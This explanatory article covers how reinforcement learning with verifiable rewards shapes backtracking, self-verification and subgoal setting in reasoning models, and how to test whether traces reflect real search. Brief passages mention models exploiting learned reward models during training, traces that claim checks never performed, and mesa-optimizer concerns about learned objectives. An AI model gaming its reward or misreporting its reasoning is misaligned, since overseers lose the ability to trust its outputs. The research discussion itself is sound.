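# Search-like reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning: backtracking, self-verification, subgoals and long deliberation

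## Background: chains of thought, verifiable rewards and the behaviors that appeared

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it gives its answer. The working can run to thousands of words, and much of it consists of false starts, corrections, smaller problems set up to help solve the main one, and rechecks of results that were already right. Programmers did not write these habits in. In the best-documented case, they developed during training that rewarded right final answers (and a tidy layout) but not the quality of the working. Such models now solve very hard problems, but it is less clear what the working contributes, and researchers disagree about how far it is a search for the answer and how far it is a manner of writing.

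A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so whatever the model has written becomes part of its input. Writing out intermediate steps can therefore help, because the model can use a sum it wrote a hundred tokens earlier. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, or trace. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, where the only task is to predict the next token of existing text, such as web pages and books.

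### A puzzle and a trace

Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show, is simple enough to illustrate what reasoning traces contain. The player combines a few given numbers, using the four basic arithmetic operations, to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used it to study reasoning because the space of possible moves is limited and success depends more on problem solving than on knowing mathematics. In their example, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, which can be reached with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

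An invented trace for this puzzle, shorter than most real ones, could run like this:

1. Start with the big numbers: 30 + 25 = 55, and 55 − 3 × 4 = 43.
2. The target is 32, so 43 is too high.
3. Adding 30 and 25 was a bad start. Back to the four numbers.
4. 32 is 8 × 4, so if multiplying by 4 comes last, the other three numbers have to give 8.
5. First job, then: make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
6. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8.
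7. That gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Check: 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target.

Line 3 is **backtracking**, abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point to try another. Line 2 and the end of line 7 are **self-verification**, checking a result the model has already produced in the same trace. Line 4 is **backward chaining**, working from the desired result back toward what is given. Line 5 is **subgoal setting**, stating an intermediate target before working toward it. Backward chaining and subgoal setting often occur together, as they do here, but the model can also state a subgoal ("first combine the two large numbers") without working backward from the target.

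Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviors because they depart from the linear reasoning usual in language models and allow more "search-like" reasoning. They gave each trace to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, with examples of each behavior, and asked it to count the distinct instances of each. This is a sensible way to measure what a trace looks like, but it can miss checking that the model doesn't write out. In one of the team's own training runs, a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it left out the remarks and wrote only successive attempts until one was right. It presumably still compared its attempts with the target in some way, since it stopped at the right answer, but a count of checking phrases would show a decline. A trace can also contain a checking phrase when the model did no check.

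### One step of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can train a model on such puzzles without worked solutions. It needs only a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For Countdown, the program evaluates the model's final expression and compares the result with 32. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including both the trace and the answer.

A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A single step goes as follows. The current model produces a group of rollouts for the same question. The checking program gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, a number that expresses how well the rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

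advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally the algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable in their context, tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable, and a larger advantage means a stronger push. (The full rule also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.)

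If two of eight rollouts on the puzzle above reach 32, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

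With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction of the group that succeeded. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65; if seven are correct, each gets about +0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, lists this effect among the algorithm's trade-offs. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

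As *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out, the advantage is constant across all the tokens of a response. Suppose one of the two correct rollouts was the seven-line trace above. Every token in it then gets an advantage of +1.73, including those in the bad start in line 1 as well as the backward chaining in line 4, which found the solution. Every token in the six failed rollouts gets −0.58, including those in any sound steps.

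Training can separate useful tokens from the rest only over many rollouts. If backtracking at a certain point makes success more likely, rollouts that backtrack there will get higher advantages on average than those that carry on, and over many groups this difference can make the backtracking more common. If a phrase has no effect on the outcome, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel, so it stays about as common as before.

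An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), aims to give more detailed feedback than one score per rollout by training a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written response. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind GRPO, dropped that network. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it explains that the model may later revise or contradict the early part of a long trace, which makes the reward hard to predict from that part. Backtracking therefore makes it harder to tell which part of a trace led to the reward.

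### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Long traces of this kind became widely known on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model learned, through large-scale reinforcement learning, to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Outsiders could do little to examine the claim about how the model reasons, because OpenAI published a few sample traces but otherwise showed users a summary generated by the model instead of the raw text.

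DeepSeek was far more open. On 22 January 2025 it posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and a version appeared in Nature that September. The model of most interest there is R1's forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and trained it directly with GRPO, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

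The reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. To check correctness, a program compared the answer with a reference or ran code on test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Neither part depended on what the reasoning said. The prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so the model did not come up with writing a trace on its own, but the prompt did not specify what the trace should contain. The team also avoided learned reward models, which are networks trained to judge quality, at this stage because in their experience models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

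Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. During training, the average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

Responses also grew longer. Guo and colleagues report that length increased steadily through training and that the model came to write hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. They attribute this to "intrinsic adaptation" alone. That is a fair description of the gradual rise, but it fits less well with the jump in both length and performance at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

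The Nature supplement reports word counts for these behaviors. Three people drew up a list of ten "reflective" words, and the number of times the model used them rose five- to sevenfold over training. The list includes "verify", "mistake" and "retry", as well as "but" and "however", which are common in any prose. Responses were also getting longer, which would account for some of the rise. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The length limit doubled at about the same point, and the counts can't show whether that contributed to the spike.

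The run became famous for a passage in which an intermediate version of the model was working out the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides, isolated the inner root, squared again and arrived at a fourth-degree equation in x. A little later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then said it would re-evaluate step by step, went back to the original equation and squared both sides.

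Guo and colleagues present this as an "aha moment" for the model and for themselves, but the extract they print supports a weaker claim. The fourth-degree equation is correct, so the pause does not follow any visible error. After the pause, the model repeats the first squaring and is considering the second when the extract ends. It may then have had an insight, or it may have repeated the same steps. Guo and colleagues write that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone", and it is hard to tell how much of the change is rethinking rather than tone.

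R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1, the main release, DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate several thousand cleaned-up traces and then used reinforcement learning. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same style. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. People therefore partly designed the voice in R1's traces and in those of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

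### Two readings

On one reading, reward trained these models to search toward a goal. The model generates alternatives, evaluates them against what the problem asks for, and uses the evaluations to decide what to try next, all in writing. DeepSeek's researchers suggest this reading when they say that their training encourages "in-context search abilities". The main evidence for it is that R1-Zero's reflective vocabulary and scores both went up, even though the model wasn't rewarded for saying "wait" or for turning back. We would expect this if reflection helped to find answers.

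The other reading is that the model learned ways of writing. The text has the form of search, but its content has little effect on what the model does next, and the scores rise for other reasons. This is plausible because a reward given to a whole rollout can reinforce useless phrases along with useful ones, and the base model could have learned the style from the many examples of worked reasoning in its training text. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence. However, the warning is about R1, and DeepSeek did not engineer R1-Zero's style in this way.

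Both readings are consistent with the 77.9%, and each could be right about different sentences of the same trace. They differ on why one line follows another. In the Countdown example, the model notes in line 2 that 43 is too high and backtracks in line 3. If the trace is search, the model backtracked because 43 missed the target. If it is a way of writing, the model would probably have written line 3 anyway, since a second attempt usually follows the first in this kind of text.

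## What separates search toward a goal from a verbal habit

The two readings differ on why the model turned back in line 3 of the Countdown trace. Deciding between them requires a definition of search that specifies what must depend on what, and then experiments that change one thing and record what follows.

### The parts of a search

The standard account of search toward a goal comes from the psychology of problem solving. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell describe a person working on a puzzle as moving through a problem space. Each node in the space is a state of knowledge, which is what the solver knows about the problem at that moment. An operator is a move that turns one state into another. The solver uses evaluations to choose which node to continue from and which operator to apply. If the current node looks bad, the solver can backtrack, which means returning to an earlier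 node.

In Countdown, a state is the set of numbers still available, and an operator combines two of them. For example, adding 25 and 30 turns 25, 30, 3 and 4 into 55, 3 and 4. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give up to six results, since subtraction and division work in either order. There are therefore up to 36 possible first moves, then 18 with three numbers left and 6 with two, which makes at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to play. A computer can run through them all in an instant, but a model that writes out each attempt needs a way to choose which ones to try.

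The goal guides the choice of the next step. Simon and Newell observe that in most problem spaces, an efficient next step depends on the problem being solved as well as the current state. Solvers commonly compare the current state with the desired one and pick an operator that reduces the difference. Good choices can remove most of the search. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where letters stand for digits and D is 5, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Many people solve it within ten minutes because they start with the columns that leave the fewest possibilities open. A short trace may therefore reflect a better search than a long one.

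**Search** means generating alternatives, evaluating them against a criterion, and using the evaluations to decide what to try or choose next. **Goal-directed search** is search whose course would change appropriately if the goal changed. A **verbal habit** is text that looks like search but whose content has little effect on what the model does next. The same sentence, such as "let me try another approach", can be part of a search in one trace and a habit in another.

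In AI safety research, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because the definition concerns internal structure, good results don't establish that a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the only search took place when a person designed the cap. Reinforcement learning searches through possible settings of a model's weights. The resulting model may also search, or it may, like the cap, do no search and consist of habits that survived training because they work.

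### Search in the text and search in the network

A language model could search in the text it writes or in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. When it searches in text, the states are expressions such as 55 − 3 × 4, and the evaluations are remarks such as "43 is too high", which help to determine the next line. When it searches in its activations, it might represent several ways of splitting up 32 and compare them with the numbers available, then write only the best one, "32 is 8 × 4".

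A model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation. The model could write out a long search after its network had already computed the answer, or search internally and write one line with no false starts. Hubinger and colleagues' word "internally" can be read in two ways, depending on what counts as the system. If the system is the network alone, only hidden search makes it an optimizer. If the system also includes the text the network is working on, written search can qualify too, with the target in the prompt as the objective.

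Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against reading much into a model's written "aha". They point out that a person's mental state has changed when they exclaim "aha", whereas a model that writes it begins its next step with only one more token of context. They are right that the word proves nothing, but their argument doesn't rule out a real change. One token can greatly alter the next computation, and the computation that produced "aha" may already have registered that an approach had failed.

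### Seven tests

Each test below changes something or compares cases, which can show the difference that search would produce. Because software picks each token partly at random, every test needs many runs with the change and many without it.

The most direct test is to change the goal. Suppose the target is 33 and the rules require all four numbers (otherwise 30 + 3 would do). Since 33 is not a multiple of 4, the plan in lines 4 and 5, to make 8 and multiply by 4, no longer works. A goal-directed model should look elsewhere, and might find (25 − 4) × 3 − 30, while a model following a habit might still try to make 8. But this change doesn't test line 3, because 43 misses both 32 and 33, so backtracking is right either way. To test line 3, the target should be 43. Line 1 then already contains the answer, and a model that still calls it a bad start isn't responding to the target.

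Another test reverses the result of a check. Suppose an experimenter changes the end of line 7 to "8 × 4 = 36, which is too high". A model that relies on its checks should resume the search or dispute the arithmetic. If it gives the same answer without comment, the check may have no effect on its answer. Line 2 is a worse place for this test because if "too high" became "too low", the model could still sensibly work backward from 32.

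An experimenter can also remove a step, for example by cutting lines 4 and 5 and letting the model continue from line 3. If those lines helped, the model should now succeed less often or take longer. Any cut might disturb the model, so the experiment needs a control. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used one with models playing four-in-a-row, a board game. They deleted a model's analysis of the move it had chosen and, in separate runs, its longest analysis of a move it had rejected. Only the first deletion often changed the model's move.

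A search should also use what it finds later in a line of reasoning to revise the choice that began it. Suppose the model considers adding 4 as the last move, which requires making 28 from 25, 30 and 3. This looks promising, since 25 + 3 = 28, but one step later the model finds that the 30 is left over. If it uses that discovery, it drops the plan and goes back to multiplying by 4. If it has chosen on first impressions, it may write down the problem and still submit 25 + 3 + 4. Chen and colleagues' players failed a test of this kind, choosing moves as if they had not looked beyond the first one.

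A model that is searching should try more distinct expressions when the problem is harder. With the same four numbers, a target of 62 takes almost no search, because the numbers add up to 62, while a target of 33 takes a good deal. A model with only a verbal habit would express doubt and recheck its work about as often for either target. The test has to count distinct attempts because Kambhampati and colleagues reasonably object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. Passing the test is still only weak evidence of search, since a model could have learned to give long answers to questions that look hard.

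A model should not retry options it has already refuted. Once it has found that 55 − 3 × 4 is 43, it should not propose the same expression ten lines later as a new idea. A careful solver might well return to 30 + 25, however, because the model dropped that start in line 3 after trying only one continuation.

Finally, an experimenter can forbid the word "Wait" by setting its probability to zero. If the model revises because its result missed the target, it should keep revising in other words ("But 43 is too high") or without comment. The small Qwen model showed that revising without comment is possible, since it kept making new attempts after it stopped remarking on the failed ones. If the model stops revising and submits 43, its revision depended on the word. Even then, a habitual "Wait" might have set off a real re-evaluation when the model could use it.

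### How the tests can mislead

Because traces repeat points, a useful step can look unnecessary when it is deleted alone. Line 5 of the Countdown trace sets the subgoal of making 8, but line 4 has already established that the other numbers must give 8. Deleting one of these lines might not affect the result, but deleting both would. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that cutting only a trace's concluding paragraphs almost never changed the move, as one would expect if the earlier analysis already implied the conclusion. Removing every statement of the same point avoids this problem.

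Silent recomputation also complicates these tests. If an experimenter deletes "30 − 25 = 5", a capable model can compute the difference within the network and continue. The model can therefore do without the written line, but it may still have used the line when it was there. The reversed check has the same problem, since a model that ignores "8 × 4 = 36" may have redone the multiplication instead of disregarding its checks. Countdown is a poor puzzle for such tests because its arithmetic is easy. The tests are more informative when they use intermediate results that the model can't compute without writing them down.

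Edits can also produce text that the model would never have written. A strong model would rarely write that 8 × 4 is 36, so its response to that error may show how it handles strange input and reveal little about its ordinary checks. Researchers can instead have the model write several continuations from the same point and compare those in which the check gives different results. But these continuations also differ in other ways, so the comparison isolates the effect of the check less well than an edit does.

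A trace can influence the model's answer without any search. If the trace states an answer and an experimenter changes that number, the model may copy the new one. The definition of goal-directed search therefore requires the course of the reasoning to change in the appropriate way, not just to change.

### Three hard cases

A short program can solve Countdown by depth-first search, following each sequence of operations to its end and then backing up to the last untried branch. It tries the 3,888 possibilities in a fixed order and stops when a result equals the target. This is search because the program generates alternatives and uses a test to decide whether to continue. It also fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition because the test is an explicit objective. But if the target changes from 32 to 33, the program still tries the same expressions in the same order and only stops at a different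 point. A trace that lists attempts until one works could be this kind of search, in which the goal determines only when to stop.

A verbal habit can also raise scores by giving the model a second attempt. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 30% of attempts and always writes "let me try another way" after the first. If the attempts are independent and it always submits the second, it still scores 30%. If it submits whichever attempt reaches the target, it scores 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. The entire gain comes from selecting between the attempts, which is a form of evaluation, even though the model retries automatically. If the attempts aren't independent, the second could also be better because the model can learn from the first. Such a trace mixes habit with evaluation, so tests of different lines should give different results.

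The third case is a model that really searches for 32 but has no aim beyond that. Its goal came from the prompt and would change with a different prompt. This is goal-directed search by the definition above, but it is not evidence of a lasting aim. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with systems that consistently pursue a coherent objective across situations. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect this, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

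### Judging goals by behavior alone

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) compared three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one follows the electricity through the machine. From the design stance, one works through its program. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has goals, such as checkmate, and information about the board, and asks what move would be most rational. For the best programs of the day, only the intentional stance was practical. Dennett claimed that treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires worked, not that it really had them.

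A decade later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) took the stronger position that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. He added in a 1988 summary, *Precis of the intentional stance*, that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards". Dennett would therefore count a Countdown solver that reliably hits its targets. He would also have to count a giant table of stored answers if the strategy predicted it equally well. Hubinger and colleagues would exclude the table, because looking up an answer involves no search.

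The intentional stance is more useful here for predicting single lines. If we treat the model as pursuing a target, we would predict that after reaching 43 it will try something else when the target is 32 and stop when the target is 43. If we knew only how such texts usually run, we would predict a second attempt in both cases. Over many altered puzzles, one of these ways of predicting should be more accurate.

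MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and imagine a family of agents that pursue it with varying success and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more often. The measure is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the system's actual choices than a uniform guess does:

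goal-directedness = maximum over β of the average of [log p(action) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and heads toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, so its average log-probability (natural log) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

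The choice of utility function matters a great deal for systems that take instructions. In a hypothetical, simplified version of Countdown, the target is 32 or 33 with equal chance, and the answer always comes to one of those numbers. A model that always hits the target named in the prompt scores 0 if utility means reaching 32, because it reaches 32 only half the time, but it scores 0.69 if utility means reaching the requested target. A model that always produces 32 scores 0.69 under the first definition and 0 under the second. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend letting the utility function depend on the instruction.

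MacDermott and colleagues also warn against applying the measure to a language model's own text. With flexible enough utility functions, any system that behaves deterministically is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so a model that always wrote "Wait" after its first attempt would get the maximum score for the goal of writing "Wait". By contrast, when the team made the goal easier to reach by enlarging the goal area in a small grid world, optimal agents scored lower, because success had become weaker evidence that they were aiming for it. The measure also describes behavior only in the situations tested. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the data, and that examining a system's internals could have advantages over studying its behavior.

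### What a convincing case looks like

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses internal evidence to argue that a small Sokoban-playing network plans. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in simulator of the game. The team counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their consequences, and acted on them.

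The researchers first trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction, far more accurately than probes given only the board. Together these predictions formed a route. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it extra computation. In some levels the agent appeared to form a route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

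They then changed the agent's plan by altering its activations to favor the long path in levels with both a short and a long one. At the network's last layer, this made the agent take the long path and solve the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. Getting it to push a box the long way round worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The effect on boxes was weaker at the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is less complete than the evidence that plans guide its actions, because it rests mainly on examples of plans changing.

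The Sokoban network was also easier to study than a language model because each position in its activations corresponds to a square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look. To get comparable evidence for the Countdown trace, an experimenter would have to find the subgoal "make 8" in the model's activations before line 5 appears, change it to "make 9", and see the model try to make 9.

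## How reward amplifies behaviors the base model already has

Training can't reward a subgoal such as "make 8" until some rollout contains it. This limit helps explain why some models learn to backtrack and check their work under RLVR while others barely improve. It is also central to a dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

### Two strategies

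Suppose a model has two strategies for Countdown. In the first, it tries a combination, compares the result with the target and backs up if it has missed. In the second, it writes one line of arithmetic and submits it. The first strategy succeeds on a fraction a of attempts and the second on a fraction b. The model uses the first with probability p, which depends on an adjustable number z, its logit, through p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is

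J = pa + (1 − p)b

Training changes z in proportion to the gradient, which is how fast J rises as z rises. J rises by a − b per unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) per unit of z, so

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(a − b)

The better strategy always gains, but its speed depends on how often the model already uses it. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.3:

| p | Gradient | Chance that at least one of 8 rollouts uses the first strategy |
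|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 99.6% |

Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, and reward favors the first, which the model picks with probability p. The push toward the first strategy is 250 times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001. If the updates are small, raising p to 0.5 takes about 41 times as many updates from 0.001 as from 0.05. If p starts at 0, it never changes. In GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, all eight would use the second strategy. Their advantages sum to zero, so the pushes on the choice they share cancel out.

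Training can also raise a strategy's success rate, a. If a has its own logit, the gradient of expected reward with respect to that logit is p × a(1 − a), where p is the probability that the model uses the strategy. Reward therefore improves a rarely used strategy slowly, and it can't improve one that never succeeds.

Reward acts directly only on what the model samples, but its effects can spread because a real model uses the same weights for all its strategies. An update that makes the model back up after 43 in one puzzle can also make it back up in puzzles it wasn't trained on.

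### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

Gandhi and colleagues tested how much the choice of base model matters by training two of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps of PPO, with four rollouts per puzzle. Both began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

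Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining substantially more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model that still seldom backtracked.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the team also changed their starting behaviors directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write traces for 1,200 Countdown puzzles, with instructions to use certain behaviors and avoid the others. One set of traces used only backtracking, three paired backtracking with one other behavior, and a fifth used all four. The team then "primed" each model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 traces from one set, and ran the same reinforcement learning as before. After this, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

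Extra length alone didn't produce the gain. One control set contained empty chains of thought, and another contained placeholder tokens that matched the length of the traces with all four behaviors. After priming on either set, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, much as it had without priming. Training on empty chains of thought also made Qwen perform worse, and it stopped exploring the behaviors it had started with.

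The most surprising result is that Llama did as well after reinforcement learning when primed with wrong solutions as when primed with correct ones. The wrong solutions showed all four behaviors but ended in incorrect answers. The derivation above suggests that priming only needs to make the behaviors common enough to sample, because reward can then favor the attempts in which they lead to a right answer. The content of the priming traces may still have mattered. A trace that fails to reach 32 can still contain a correct check that 43 is too high, so the wrong solutions may have taught sound checking.

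When Llama began with all four behaviors, training increased backtracking and verification but suppressed subgoal setting and backward chaining. However, each suppressed behavior persisted when the model was primed with only that behavior and backtracking. In the formula, b is the success rate of whatever the model would otherwise do, so a behavior can become less common because a better one is available. The suppression of subgoal setting and backward chaining therefore doesn't show that they were useless.

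Priming on Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to that task, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried training data from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from this and a similar collection. The team selected documents that contained the behaviors and, as a control, documents that showed little sign of them. They had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had after further pretraining on the set with the behaviors, but showed limited improvement after pretraining on the control set.

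This is good evidence that the behaviors matter beyond one puzzle, but the experiment involved more than filtering web pages. For the first set, Qwen-2.5-32B was instructed to include the behaviors in the rewritten thoughts, so Llama was partly imitating that model's way of showing them.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If reward amplifies what a model already does, reflection should appear in base models. According to the summary in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) found "aha moments" in base models before any reinforcement learning, and strong reasoning in Qwen2.5 base models even without structured prompts. The famous pause in R1-Zero's trace may therefore not have been a new kind of behavior.

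Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something similar on the hardest problems of AIME 2024. They drew 2,048 samples from a base model, and the correct solutions they picked out by hand tended to be long and reflective. If a solution appears only a few times in 2,048 attempts, training on that problem alone would reinforce it slowly, but training on easier problems can make the same habits common much sooner. The samples don't show what the reflection contributed to the correct solutions.

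In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) studied how models shift from one way of reasoning to another. They sorted models' traces into patterns, such as checking after each step or only at the end. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the model the beginning of a trace that followed it and let the model finish. After RLVR, models used the most successful patterns more often (p changed), but each pattern's success rate (a or b) often stayed about the same, especially on an easy version of Countdown.

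The choice of method can also depend on the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to do arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols for the digits. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forward. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest by undoing the operations one by one. Some of the fine-tuned models learned only one method, while others learned both but applied them at random.

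The team then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Accuracy went from 57% to 58% for models that knew only the forward method, from 25% to 51% for those that knew only the backward method, and from 47% to 96% for those that knew both. Within about 40 steps, the models that knew both learned to choose the method that suited each problem, rather than favoring one throughout. They then more slowly became better at carrying it out.

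When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the share of forward problems in training from 50% to 75% or 90%, the share of forward reasoning closely followed. A behavior can therefore become more common because more of the training problems call for it, which makes the counts of reflective words from the R1-Zero run harder to interpret.

### Patterns of conversation

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, give a different description of what reward amplifies. They argue that reasoning models imitate a discussion among people with different views, and that checking and backtracking can arise from this exchange. They used a language model to look for four conversational behaviors in traces for 8,262 problems: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them.

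After adjusting for trace length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, to ask and answer its own questions. It was 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile views. Most of these behaviors were also more frequent on harder problems. But the difference isn't all due to reward, because DeepSeek deliberately gave R1's training traces a conversational style.

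The team's training experiments avoid that difficulty. When they trained base models on Countdown with rewards only for accuracy and format, the models began to question themselves and shift perspective more often. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B improved faster when they were first fine-tuned on conversational traces rather than monologues, particularly early in training. We would expect this head start if priming makes a useful pattern common enough for reward to reinforce it quickly.

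It is harder to tell whether conversation itself helped, because a line like "Is 43 the target? No, too high" is both a question with an answer and a check. Conversational traces may work because they contain more checks, because disagreement brings up more alternatives, or both.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that current RLVR doesn't give models fundamentally new ways to reason. Their experiments mainly measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

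Suppose that training raises q from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem but lowers it from 0.02 to 0 on another. With one attempt each, the average score rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model is nearly certain to solve both problems, while the trained model solves only the first, so the average falls from 99.7% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing of curves in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

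A model given many attempts can also guess a correct answer, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The team also found that the trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own likelier responses. However, they checked this on only two AIME problems, and predictable text doesn't mean that the base model would often produce the whole solution.

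Rewarding right answers can make a model worse at some problems because training favors whatever works best on average. If one strategy works best on most puzzles, the model may stop using a second one, even on puzzles that only the second can solve. The models that matched their method to the problem avoided this, but they had trained on both kinds of puzzle.

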